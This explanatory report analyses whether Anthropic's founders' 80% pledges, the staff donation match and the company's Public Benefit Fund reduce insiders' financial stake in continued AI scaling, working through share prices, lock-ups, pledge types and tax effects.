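# Charitable pledges of AI company shares and whether they weaken staff stakes in continued scaling

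## Shares, pledges and what a pause would cost a shareholder

AI companies pay their founders and much of their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, holders have promised a good part of that equity to charity. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of theirs, and the company has a matching program that adds its own shares to what employees give.

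Many of the same people have some say in how fast Anthropic scales. Scaling means building more capable models with more computing power, data and spending. A pause means stopping or deliberately slowing the training or release of such models, at one company or at all of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX echoed him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). A pause could lower the price of an AI company's shares. Someone who has pledged their shares to charity would personally lose less than someone who has not, but their gift would be worth less.

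Anthropic's share price has been public since November 2026. The company sold shares to the public at $83 each, and trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November under the ticker ANT (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share*, 2026). Anthropic then had about 5,300 employees and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSL.

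Anthropic's value is reported as both $1.5 trillion and $1.1 trillion, and both figures are right. The lower one counts the 13.2 billion shares that existed after the offering. The higher one, the "fully diluted" value, adds shares that staff can still claim or may one day receive. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a blog post and so not the strongest source, divides the added shares into 1.77 billion employee options, 1.07 billion share units that staff have not yet earned, and 2.05 billion shares that Anthropic has set aside for future grants.

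The price has swung widely since. It fell below $83 on 24 November, touched $73.85 the next day and hit a record $122.18 on 3 December, by the account in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. For someone with 100,000 shares, the gap between that low and that high, eight days apart, comes to $4.8 million. (CNA's market value of roughly $1.63 trillion at the record fits a count of existing shares only, so the figure to compare it with is the $1.1 trillion.)

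### From grant to cash

An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price. Anthropic's employee options have an average strike of $2.91, according to Freedom Bunker, so at a share price of $83 each one is worth about $80 before tax. With a strike that low, an option behaves almost exactly like a share, losing 52% of its value if the share price halves. An option with a strike close to the current price would be worth nothing to exercise after the same fall. With a restricted stock unit, the company promises to give the employee a share at a later date, and the employee pays nothing for it.

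Staff earn either kind in instalments by staying at the company, a process called vesting. In technology companies it usually takes about four years, and an employee who leaves early forfeits whatever has not vested. The 1.07 billion unvested units at Anthropic were worth about $89 billion at the listing price, an average of $17 million per employee, though the company surely did not spread them evenly. A fall in price therefore reduces the value of both the shares staff already have and those they are still working for. Vesting also limits giving, since employees can promise unvested shares but cannot hand them over until they vest.

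Shares in a private company are hard to sell. According to Forge, a marketplace for private shares, Anthropic warned that any transfer of its stock without its approval would be void. Staff had to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale in which they may sell some shares at a set price. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes one from May 2025. Current and former staff with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million per person, and Anthropic bought them at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion. Eighteen months later the company listed at more than twenty times that valuation. It had issued many new shares in between, so each share rose by less, but staff who hit the cap in 2025 still gained on the shares it had kept them from selling.

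A listing lets staff sell shares on the public market, but not immediately. Insiders sign a lock-up agreement, which bars them from selling or transferring most of their shares for a period after the listing. Many Anthropic employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so most of their wealth moves with the share price until then.

### Why a pause could lower the price

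Anthropic took in roughly $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and made an operating loss of $1.3 billion, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears*. People who bought at $83 valued the company at $1.1 trillion. That value only makes sense if revenue grows a great deal, and a pause puts that growth in doubt.

Growth at Anthropic has come from new models. Yeni Şafak reported in *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* that more than 80% of last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A six-month pause could put that four fifths of revenue at risk because customers can switch to other providers. The estimate would be too high if they had no alternative.

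The figure measures how fast customers move to the newest model. They could move to a rival's model if Anthropic paused alone. But if every developer paused, there would be no newer model to move to, and Anthropic might keep much of its revenue.

Anthropic's costs would continue during a pause. It has committed to pay more than $70 billion for computing over the next 12 months and more than $450 billion by 2030, with a further $450 billion due by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. The 12-month commitment is slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic had $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and the listing has since brought in some $80 billion more. A pause of a few months would therefore be very unlikely to bankrupt it, and shareholders would feel the loss of growth long before bankruptcy became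 a risk.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI systems to build better ones faster, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. He also thinks it is unwilling to slow down on its own. He is a critic, but Anthropic's own wording is consistent with his reading. The company tells investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also warns, in a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, that its governance could lead to decisions that "negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", the ordinary shares. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so these warnings show that the company sees the risk but give little indication of its size.

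A pause might cause a smaller fall in the share price, or none. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns, and Axios, in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), suggested that some investors might discount the stock for that reason. If they already have, today's price reflects part of the cost of a future pause. Continuing to scale also carries risks for shareholders. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports Anthropic's warning that a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. A pause that prevented such an incident might be better than continuing, even for someone who cared only about the share price.

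One short delay also gives some evidence of how investors react to a pause. At the end of November, Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January to improve safety and security. On 30 November the shares rose 15.9%, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*. The rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, because the same machine-written alert lists the delay as bad news for the stock, and a higher revenue estimate and Anthropic's entry into a widely followed share index as good news. Still, a delay of about six weeks with a set restart date did not stop the shares from rising. Investors might react differently to an open-ended halt, which nobody has tried.

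### The people who decide also hold the shares

A conflict of interest exists when someone has to make a judgement on behalf of others and personally stands to gain or lose from the result. It is enough that the private interest could bias the judgement and that outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had, even if the person is honest and decides correctly.

Each of Anthropic's founders held between 241 and 245 million shares on 30 September, counting some options, according to the prospectus figures in The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A $10 fall in the share price would therefore cost each of them about $2.4 billion on paper. They also control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned company.

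Anthropic has set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a counterweight, and the trust elects a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the share price. But on thezvi's reading, the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of share, and he reports that their voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, with larger pledges bringing more votes.

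Most influence over safety is less formal than a vote. Someone has to judge whether a test result is worrying enough to delay a release, and that person probably owns shares. Anthropic's managers seem alert to this. Interviewers have reportedly asked job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) quotes one candidate who admitted in the interview that they would not be happy. It is hard to know what a company should do with such an honest answer, since a candidate who wanted the job badly enough could easily have said the opposite.

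### Three things called a pledge

People use "pledge" for promises that differ a lot in law. Suppose an employee has 100,000 vested shares, worth $8.3 million at the listing price, and pledges half of them, and the price then halves. This example ignores tax and the match.

Suppose first that she has only stated an intention to give, in an interview or on a public list of donors. She still owns all 100,000 shares and can change her mind. The whole $4.15 million loss is legally hers, and she decides how much of it to pass on to charity. She can give the 50,000 shares as planned, now worth about $2.1 million, or keep all her shares because she is less rich than she thought.

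Now suppose she has signed a binding promise. She still owns the shares until she transfers them, but the charity has a claim on her that a court may enforce, depending on the wording and the local law. How the loss is divided depends on whether she promised shares or a sum of money. If she promised 50,000 shares, the charity gets half the money it expected and she owes nothing more. If she promised $4.15 million, she has to hand over all 100,000 shares to cover it, and she bears the whole loss.

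If the gift is complete, she has transferred the 50,000 shares and cannot take them back. The charity takes the loss when the price falls, unless it had already sold the shares at $83. Many donors give to a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity that receives the gift now and pays it out later on the donor's advice. The donor no longer owns the shares, but she can still advise on where the money goes, and after the fall there is less of it to give.

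| Kind of pledge | Who owns the shares | Who bears a fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Revocable statement of intent | The donor | The donor, who can pass the loss on to charity by giving less |
| Binding promise of a number of shares | The donor, until transfer | The charity, on the promised shares |
| Binding promise of a sum of money | The donor, until transfer | The donor, as long as she can pay |
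| Completed gift | The charity or fund | The charity or fund, until it sells |

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to a spokesperson cited in a KSL report. They can no longer spend those shares on themselves, but if the nonprofit still holds them, a pause that lowered the share price would leave it with less to spend.

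### Two stakes

A donor can therefore lose in two ways if the share price falls. Her personal stake is what she would lose for her own use. Her charitable stake is what her giving budget would lose. That budget is everything she can direct to charity, including any shares her employer adds. In the example, a completed gift of half her shares halves her personal stake and gives her a charitable stake for as long as the fund holds the donated shares.

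Whether pledges weaken the interest of AI company staff in continued scaling depends partly on how much of their personal stake the pledges made so far have removed. It also depends on whether the charitable stake gives donors a separate reason to resist a pause, perhaps one that is easier to act on with a clear conscience.

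## What the founders have promised, and the company fund that grows with the share price

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The first reported mention of the pledge was a passing remark in December 2024. Dario Amodei put it in writing in January 2026, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, and it was in the prospectus by November.

In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as voluntary statements of charitable intent that each founder can revoke and that create no legal obligation, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, a Ukrainian agency's summary of TechCrunch's reporting.

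The disclaimer is weak evidence about what the founders intend. A careful lawyer would include it whether or not the founders meant to give, because without it a disappointed charity or shareholder might sue. Still, the founders could have signed binding agreements, or moved shares into a nonprofit before the listing, as Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did.

The holdings in the prospectus suggest that the founders have given away few of their shares so far. All seven have almost the same number, so anyone who had given away a large block would stand out, unless all seven had given away the same amount. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC that at least one co-founder would soon make a donation, of unstated size, to Trump Accounts, a savings program for children, according to KSL.

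### Wealth or equity

The sources differ on whether the founders have promised 80% of their wealth, their equity or their personal shares. Fortune (2026), Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* and Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* use "wealth", as does Amodei's essay. KSL and The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* use "equity", and UNN's summary of the prospectus refers to the founders' personal shares. The Associated Press, which wrote several of these stories, has used both "wealth" and "equity", so its journalists probably treat them as the same thing.

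Promising 80% of their wealth and promising 80% of their shares are nearly the same for now, assuming the founders own little of value besides Anthropic stock. The two promises differ once a founder sells. Amodei received about $280 million for shares he sold at the listing. If he has promised 80% of his wealth, about $224 million of that should go to charity. If he has promised 80% of whatever shares he holds on the day he gives, he can keep all the cash. A founder could then sell every share before giving and owe charity nothing, which surely none of them intends. The founders most likely mean 80% of what their Anthropic shares eventually bring, whether they donate the shares or the proceeds.

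Both wordings promise a fraction rather than a fixed sum, so the amount for charity rises and falls with the share price. But neither requires a founder to keep the pledged shares until donating them. A founder who is free to sell could move the money into cash or a broad index fund, and a pause at Anthropic would then do little damage to the money set aside. The founders have sold very little so far, so almost all of the promised money still depends on the share price.

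### What a fall in the price would cost the founders

Dario Amodei's 245.3 million shares were worth about $20.4 billion at the listing price of $83. If he fulfills his promise, he will give about $16.3 billion of that to charity and keep about $4.1 billion.

| Share price | All his shares | The 20% he would keep | The 80% he would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the listing price) | $10.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $8.1 billion |
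| $83 (listing price) | $20.4 billion | $4.1 billion | $16.3 billion |
| $122.18 (record of 3 December) | $30.0 billion | $6.0 billion | $24.0 billion |

If the price halved from $83, Amodei would lose about $2 billion of his own money and his charities would lose about $8.1 billion. Without the pledge, the whole $10.2 billion loss would be his. The pledge therefore takes away four fifths of his personal stake and turns it into a charitable stake of the same size. (These figures ignore tax. Selling shares triggers capital gains tax and donating them generally does not, so he could spend rather less than $4.1 billion.)

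The $4.1 billion Amodei would keep is about 240 times the average value of an Anthropic employee's unvested share units, so a founder who gives away 80% still has far more money that depends on the share price than a typical colleague who gives away nothing. The $8.1 billion that charity would lose is about as much as Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded, has directed since 2014. KSL puts that total at more than $8 billion. Anyone who thinks those grants saved many lives should expect Amodei to care about charity losing a similar sum, even though he would not have kept any of it.

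According to figures in The Financial Express, the seven founders together had about 1.70 billion shares. At $83 each, these were worth $141 billion, and 80% of that is $113 billion. KSL reports $112 billion, a small difference given that the founders sold some shares at the listing and 80% of what remained comes to $111 billion. The $113 billion and $111 billion figures are both slightly too high because the holdings include some options and unvested units, as well as shares that Amodei only votes on behalf of others. If the price halved, the seven would lose about $14 billion of what they plan to keep and $57 billion of what they plan to give away.

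All of this assumes that each founder still donates 80% after the fall, which the pledge doesn't require. Suppose Amodei decided to keep $4.1 billion whatever happened. With his shares worth $10.2 billion, he would then donate $6.1 billion, or 60%, and charity would absorb the entire $10.2 billion fall. He could also make up some of the charities' loss from the 20% he had planned to keep. He would make either choice after the price had fallen, when keeping the promise would be hardest.

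The founders have also sold some of their shares for cash, which a fall in the share price would not affect. Each sold 3,378,378 shares at the listing for about $280 million before fees and tax, or nearly $2 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. That many shares would have raised almost exactly $250 million at $74, the middle of the price range Anthropic first proposed. TechCrunch, as cited by UNN, infers that each founder aimed to raise $250 million and got $30 million more because the final price was higher.

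The sale covered only 1.4% of each founder's holding, so it hardly reduces the amounts in the table. If Amodei's sold shares came out of the fifth he means to keep, a halving of the share price would still cost him personally about $1.9 billion. But the sale means he can now live in great comfort whatever happens to Anthropic.

After the sale, Amodei reported holding 202.8 million shares and share units directly and another 35.9 million through trusts over which he has investment or voting control, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Sells Shares Following Recent Nasdaq IPO*. The filing as reported doesn't identify the trusts as charitable, and wealthy people use trusts for many purposes, including inheritance, so these may not be the start of his giving.

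The founders would keep control of the company even if they gave their shares away. Their majority of the general shareholder vote comes from a single special share, which belongs to their joint company, Founder LLC, and has no claim on profits or assets. Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC, however many ordinary shares they own, so a founder who donated all of them would still have the same say as each of the other six. This removes one common excuse for putting off a large gift, since founders elsewhere often need their shares to stay in charge. It also means that the founders could one day hold this power with a large charitable stake in the company and hardly any personal one.

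### The Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic added its own pledge to those of its founders, announcing that it would commit 5% of its shares to the new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reported that the plan needed stockholders' approval. Stockholders have presumably approved it, because the fund had received the shares by the time UA.News published *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which draws partly on TechCrunch.

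The fund has nearly 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at a price of $95. That is 5% of roughly 17 billion shares, so Anthropic seems to have counted staff options and unvested units along with the 13.2 billion shares that exist. Anthropic says the fund, the founders' 80% pledges and the staff matching program together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public purposes. The founders' pledges make up about 8 percentage points of that, based on the same count of 17 billion.

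Anthropic owns the fund outright. It set the fund up as a limited liability company rather than a tax-exempt charity because it believes this allows more kinds of giving, such as direct payments to particular groups of people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The company has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. In October it had not yet published who would govern the fund, who could receive money or when payments would begin.

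Moving shares into a company that Anthropic owns does not complete the gift in the sense used earlier. The shares leave Anthropic's control only when the fund pays them out, or sells them and pays out the cash. Until then, Anthropic could presumably change the fund's purpose, unless the governance rules it has promised to publish prevent that. Elon Musk suggested "giving the shares directly to the public" instead. His company xAI competes with Anthropic, so he has an obvious interest in embarrassing it, but his proposal would at least have put the shares outside Anthropic's control.

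The fund is unusual in that its stake can grow. For every 50% increase in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board may add another 2% of the company's shares. Business Today reports that these additions are at the board's discretion, as do Sultan and Shah, although Anthropic's website makes them sound automatic by describing a structure that "increases the stake as the company grows".

Anthropic had not disclosed the baseline as of October. UA.News later reported that it is the listing price of $83, which puts the first threshold at about $124.50. If the board adds the 2% at that point, the fund's stake will rise from 5% to 7% of the company. With the share price up 50%, the fund will be worth 2.1 times as much as at listing (7/5 × 1.5).

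| Share price | Fund's stake | Value of the fund | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 | 5% | $35 billion | 0.5 times |
| $83 | 5% | $71 billion | 1 |
| $124.50, before any addition | 5% | $106 billion | 1.5 times |
| $124.50, after the board adds 2% | 7% | $148 billion | 2.1 times |

The $42 billion difference between the last two rows has to come from the other shareholders. If Anthropic creates new shares for the fund, everyone else's combined stake shrinks from 95% to 93%. Amodei's holding would gain $10.2 billion from the rise in price and then lose about $640 million to the new shares, so a founder has little selfish reason to vote against the addition.

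The terms reported so far add shares to the fund as the price rises but don't take any back if it later falls. The fund's value can therefore rise more than in proportion to the share price, but falls only in proportion to it. The thresholds after the first are less clear. The second is $166 if each step is half of the original $83, or about $187 if each step is half of the price at the last threshold. As of October, Anthropic had not said how it would calculate the thresholds or whether it would cap the fund's stake.

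These thresholds are within reach. At its record on 3 December, the share price was less than 2% short of $124.50. A board that was considering a pause on that day would have known that a small further rise would open the way to an extra $42 billion for public purposes, and that a fall would put it off, perhaps for good. (It is uncertain whether a single day above the threshold would be enough.)

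Someone who wants Anthropic to be willing to pause probably needn't worry much about this. The directors don't get the money. They can refuse the extra 2% if the share price reaches the threshold, and they could presumably ask stockholders to approve more shares for the fund if it doesn't. A pause would therefore not deprive the public of anything it had a right to. Anthropic warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and a director who thought the next training run carried a serious risk of that kind would be foolish to go ahead for the sake of a larger grant budget.

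The worry is more reasonable when the danger is moderate and the evidence unclear, as would probably be the case in most real decisions. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told Boston 25 News that the real test for a public benefit corporation comes when the public benefit is costly. A pause seems to be such a test, since it would put safety ahead of the share price. The fund complicates the test because a higher share price would also benefit the public. A director arguing against a pause could truthfully say that it would cost the fund tens of billions of dollars.

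This matters most for the directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects, since the trust exists to counter the influence of the share price. The fund gives even a director who cares only about the mission a reason to want a high price. The strength of that reason depends on how quickly the fund sells its shares. Anthropic's announced $200 million for studying AI's effect on workers is about a quarter of 1% of $80 billion. At that pace, the fund would hold nearly all its shares for decades.

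### Founders of other AI companies

No founder of another large AI company has made a promise quite like that of Anthropic's founders. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed the Giving Pledge with his husband, Oliver Mulherin, in May 2024. Signatories of this public campaign, which Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett began in 2010, promise to give away more than half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. The organisers call this a moral commitment, and it has no more legal force than the Anthropic founders' pledges.

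Altman's case differs from Amodei's because Altman has said he owns no shares in the company he runs. He said so at a US Senate hearing in May 2023, and when OpenAI restructured in October 2025, press reports stated that he had received none. OpenAI could have granted him some since. If it hasn't, his wealth lies mostly in his investments in other companies, and his pledge barely changes his interest in OpenAI's continued scaling because he had very little personal stake in its share price to give up. He may have other reasons to want OpenAI to grow, such as status and power, but a charitable pledge doesn't affect those either.

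Elon Musk signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. His AI business is now part of SpaceX, so his stake in scaling is held through stock that also covers rockets and satellites. His pledge does not commit any particular share of that stock.

Mark Zuckerberg's pledge comes closer to the Anthropic founders'. In 2015 he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares over their lifetimes. Facebook has since become Meta, which develops frontier AI models, so the pledge now gives them a charitable stake in AI scaling, though it had nothing to do with AI when they made it. They too chose to give through a limited liability company, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. But Zuckerberg controls Meta through his own shares, which carry extra votes, and he said in 2015 that he meant to keep his majority of the votes for the foreseeable future. That gives him a reason to hold on to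 his shares that Amodei doesn't have, because Amodei's vote in Founder LLC is fixed.

The nearest equivalent of Anthropic's fund is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it announced that the foundation would hold a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and would receive more shares if the share price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. Both companies have promised, or at least allowed for, a larger share for public purposes if they grow enough. But Anthropic's board decides how much its fund receives, while the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board and would have to weigh a pause against the value of its own endowment.

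## How staff gifts are matched, held and sold

Anthropic's employees have pledged far fewer shares than its founders, perhaps 240 million compared with 1.36 billion. But the company matches each share an early employee gives with three more. If everyone keeps their pledges, charities will receive more than three times as many shares as the staff give.

### The terms of the match

Anthropic matches early employees' gifts at 3:1 on up to half of their equity, and later employees' gifts at 1:1 on up to a quarter. The lower rate applies to anyone whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024, according to the plan's wording in Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. Some accounts date the change to 2025, but the plan's wording is better evidence. Anthropic did not cut the rate for employees who already had the 3:1 match.

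Anthropic's match for later employees has a lower limit as well as a lower rate, which widens the gap in what charities receive. Suppose two employees each have 100,000 vested shares and give as much as Anthropic will match. The early employee gives 50,000 shares and Anthropic adds 150,000, so her charities get 200,000 shares, twice her original holding, worth $16.6 million at the listing price of $83. The later employee gives 25,000 and Anthropic adds 25,000, so his charities get 50,000 shares, half his original holding, worth $4.15 million.

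Anthropic matches donations in shares, not dollars. For later staff, the plan provides "one non-voting share for each donated share equivalent", whatever the price that day. If the price halves between the pledge and the gift, the donated and matching shares both lose half their value. The matching shares are Class N stock, which has no general voting rights and converts to ordinary Class A stock when its owner sells it to an outsider. Receiving non-voting shares therefore doesn't disadvantage a charity that wants money for its work.

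Anthropic's accounts show one round of matching. Staff donated shares in August 2026, and the company recorded a $2 billion expense for the match in the third quarter. In October it gave the charities about 28 million Class N shares. Protos calculated from these figures that the board had valued the stock at about $71.43 a share. By the listing in November the shares were worth $2.3 billion, so the charities gained $300 million because the match was made in stock.

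The match covers gifts to 501(c)(3) organisations, the main US category of tax-exempt charity, which includes the public charities that run donor-advised funds (DAFs). Staff choose which of these organisations to support. But a 501(c)(3) organisation may not support political candidates and can do only a limited amount of lobbying, so an employee who thinks the best use of the money is to elect politicians who would regulate AI gets no match for donations to that cause. For this reason, at least one employee who pledged half their equity has since wondered publicly whether the pledge was a mistake.

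### How much staff have pledged

According to its prospectus, Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that staff had made before 30 September. TechCrunch estimated that the staff's pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion, as UA.News reported. At about $95 a share, the price UA.News used to value the company's Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion is about 242 million shares. This is consistent with the reserve if about 84% of the reserved shares are for gifts matched 3:1.

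| | Early staff (3:1) | Later staff (1:1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching shares reserved | 462 million | 88 million | 550 million |
| Staff shares pledged | 154 million | 88 million | 242 million |
| Staff shares at $95 | $14.6 billion | $8.4 billion | $23 billion |
| Matching shares at $95 | $43.9 billion | $8.4 billion | $52 billion |

(The match comes to $52 billion here and not $53 billion because the reserve is slightly larger than 550 million.)

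Staff and the company together would give about 792 million shares, so each $10 change in the share price changes the value of their gifts by nearly $8 billion. That value rose by about $38 billion between the share price's low on 25 November and its record on 3 December, and swings this large make it hard for grantmakers to plan a budget.

These estimates are roughly consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 20% of its shares for public purposes. The fund's 850 million shares, the founders' 1.36 billion and the 792 million from the matching program add up to about 3 billion. That is 18% of the 17 billion shares that Anthropic seems to use as its total, or 23% of the 13.2 billion that existed after the listing. The sum excludes anything staff have pledged beyond the limit that Anthropic matches, since the company didn't need to reserve shares for that.

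This reserve can't match more than a minority of the founders' own pledges, if it matches any. Matching their 1.36 billion shares even at 1:1 would take more than twice as many shares as Anthropic has set aside.

Anthropic has not disclosed what share of its staff take part. The 242 million pledged shares are less than 9% of the roughly 2.84 billion shares covered by staff options and unvested share units, and a smaller fraction of all staff equity, because many staff also own shares outright. If everyone had pledged up to the limit, the fraction would be between a quarter and a half. Most staff equity is therefore outside the program, either because few people take part or because many pledge only a little.

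Those who take part are disproportionately early employees. Anthropic had just over 800 employees in May 2025, a year after the cut-off for the 3:1 match, and has about 5,300 now, so at most about 15% of current staff can have the old terms, and probably a good deal fewer. By the estimate above, people with the old terms pledged 64% of all pledged shares, though some of them may have since left the company. Early employees are also more likely to be senior, so the pledges are probably concentrated among people whose opinion on a pause would have some influence.

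At least 50 current and former Anthropic staff have taken the Giving What We Can pledge to give at least 10% of their income for life, according to Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report. They include the co-founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark and the safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Fifty people would be about 1% of the current workforce. The number of people who have pledged shares is probably higher, because employees can use the match without joining Giving What We Can.

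### Whether a staff pledge binds

Accounts differ on whether the staff pledges are enforceable. UA.News notes that the final amount depends on whether employees fulfil their commitments, which makes the pledges sound optional. At least one employee has described his pledge of half his equity as legally binding. Both accounts could be right, since people sometimes break binding promises, and Anthropic may not have used the same form for everyone.

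The prospectus describes the founders' pledges as revocable, but the founders made them outside the matching plan, so this doesn't show that staff can revoke theirs. The parts of the plan quoted in the press don't settle whether they can, either. In its accounts, Anthropic recorded the cost of the August match in the quarter when staff gave the shares, which suggests that its duty to match begins with the gift and not with the pledge. An employee might still be obliged to give the shares from the day she signs the pledge.

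At least some staff pledges are probably binding, though the evidence is mainly one person's description of his own pledge. It is also unclear who would enforce them. If an employee has promised shares to charity but hasn't yet named one, no particular charity has an obvious claim. Anthropic could perhaps sue, but it would be unusual for a company to take its own staff to court for giving too little to charity.

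Losing the match is probably a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit. If the early employee in the example backed out, she would keep 50,000 shares worth $4.15 million before tax, and her charities would lose 200,000 shares worth $16.6 million. Someone who signed up because she cared about those charities would find it hard to back out.

### One share, from pledge to grant

Suppose an early employee bought a share more than a year ago by exercising an option at $2.91, the average strike price, and has pledged it. The pledge itself saves her no tax, because US law allows a deduction only for a completed gift. She still owns the share, and its value rises and falls with Anthropic's.

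For now, a staff member may have to keep most of her shares. Under the lock-up, staff could sell 10% of their shares on listing day and can sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. For many staff, the lock-up also covers gifts, so they have to delay any large donation planned for this winter.

The lock-up ends in stages. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* lists up to 316 million shares for release on the first trading day, about 1.3 billion more in four releases between mid-December and early February, and up to 1.7 billion after the annual results. The largest release, of up to 3 billion, comes after the results for the first quarter of 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever is earlier, and so by mid-May at the latest. These figures predate Anthropic's enlarged offering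 and include shares held by some other shareholders as well as staff, so they are a better guide to the timing than to the amounts.

After their first two opportunities to sell, most Anthropic staff must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written instruction that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The rules require at least 30 days between signing the plan and the first sale, and Anthropic is making many employees wait 60, Mint reports. Most technology companies require these plans only for senior executives. Anthropic's broader requirement is meant to let managers talk openly with staff about sensitive matters without tempting anyone to trade on the information.

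A planned pause would be inside information. An employee who learned of one in confidence could not sell before the announcement, because the plan would not allow it and because it would be insider trading. Giving the shares to a DAF before the announcement would also be risky, since the US market regulator has warned that a gift timed on inside knowledge can break the same rules as a sale. She would therefore bear the fall in price like other shareholders.

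Once the lock-up allows it, she decides when to give the share. She pays much less tax if she gives the share itself than if she sells it and gives the cash. If she sold at $83, she would have a gain of about $80. A Californian in the top bracket pays roughly 37% on that in federal and state tax, or about $30, which would leave $53 to give. If she gives the share, nobody pays tax on the gain and the charity gets the full $83. She can also deduct the $83 from her taxable income, which saves her about $29 at the top federal rate.

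So giving the share away costs her far less than its price. She gives up $53 that she could have spent and gets $29 back, a net cost of $24. The charity gets $83 from her and, at 3:1, another $249 from Anthropic. (State deductions would lower her cost a little further.)

The deduction also leaves her with a small personal stake in the price of a share she has pledged, because its value depends on the share price on the day of the gift. If the price falls to $41.50 before she gives, her tax saving falls from $29 to about $14.50. Once she completes the gift, the deduction is fixed and this stake ends.

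However, many donors won't be able to use the whole deduction. Gifts of appreciated shares can offset at most 30% of a donor's income in any one year, and she can carry the rest forward for only five years. Someone with an income of $1 million a year who gives $10 million in shares could deduct about $1.8 million in all. To deduct more, she needs more income, and the easiest way to get it is to sell some of her other shares in the same period. The tax rules thus encourage large donors to sell at about the time they give, which also lowers their personal stake.

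Most staff will probably give through a DAF. Anthropic works with several providers, including Daffy, according to KSL. Once staff donate a share, the charity that runs the fund, known as the sponsor, owns it. The matching shares may come later, as in the August round, when they followed about two months after the gifts.

The sponsor now decides whether the money still depends on Anthropic, and it usually follows the donor's advice. Many sponsors sell listed shares as soon as they can and put the proceeds into a mix of funds that the donor picks. Some let donors keep a large holding in one company. Sponsors are charities and pay no tax on the sale, so donors have no tax reason to delay it.

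If the fund sells the stock and diversifies, a later pause at Anthropic would do little harm to the donor's giving budget. A pause across the whole industry would do more, because broad index funds now hold a lot of stock in AI companies and their suppliers. If the fund keeps the stock, her giving budget still depends fully on Anthropic's share price, so two employees who make identical gifts could have very different stakes in the company a month later.

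Donors may be reluctant to let the fund sell. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held a tender offer at $25.91 a share, and staff DAFs reportedly sold about $250 million of stock in it, though that figure is unconfirmed. Those shares would have been worth about $800 million at the listing. Selling was prudent and made the money available for grants half a year sooner, but a donor who saw the shares rise afterward might well decide to hold on next time.

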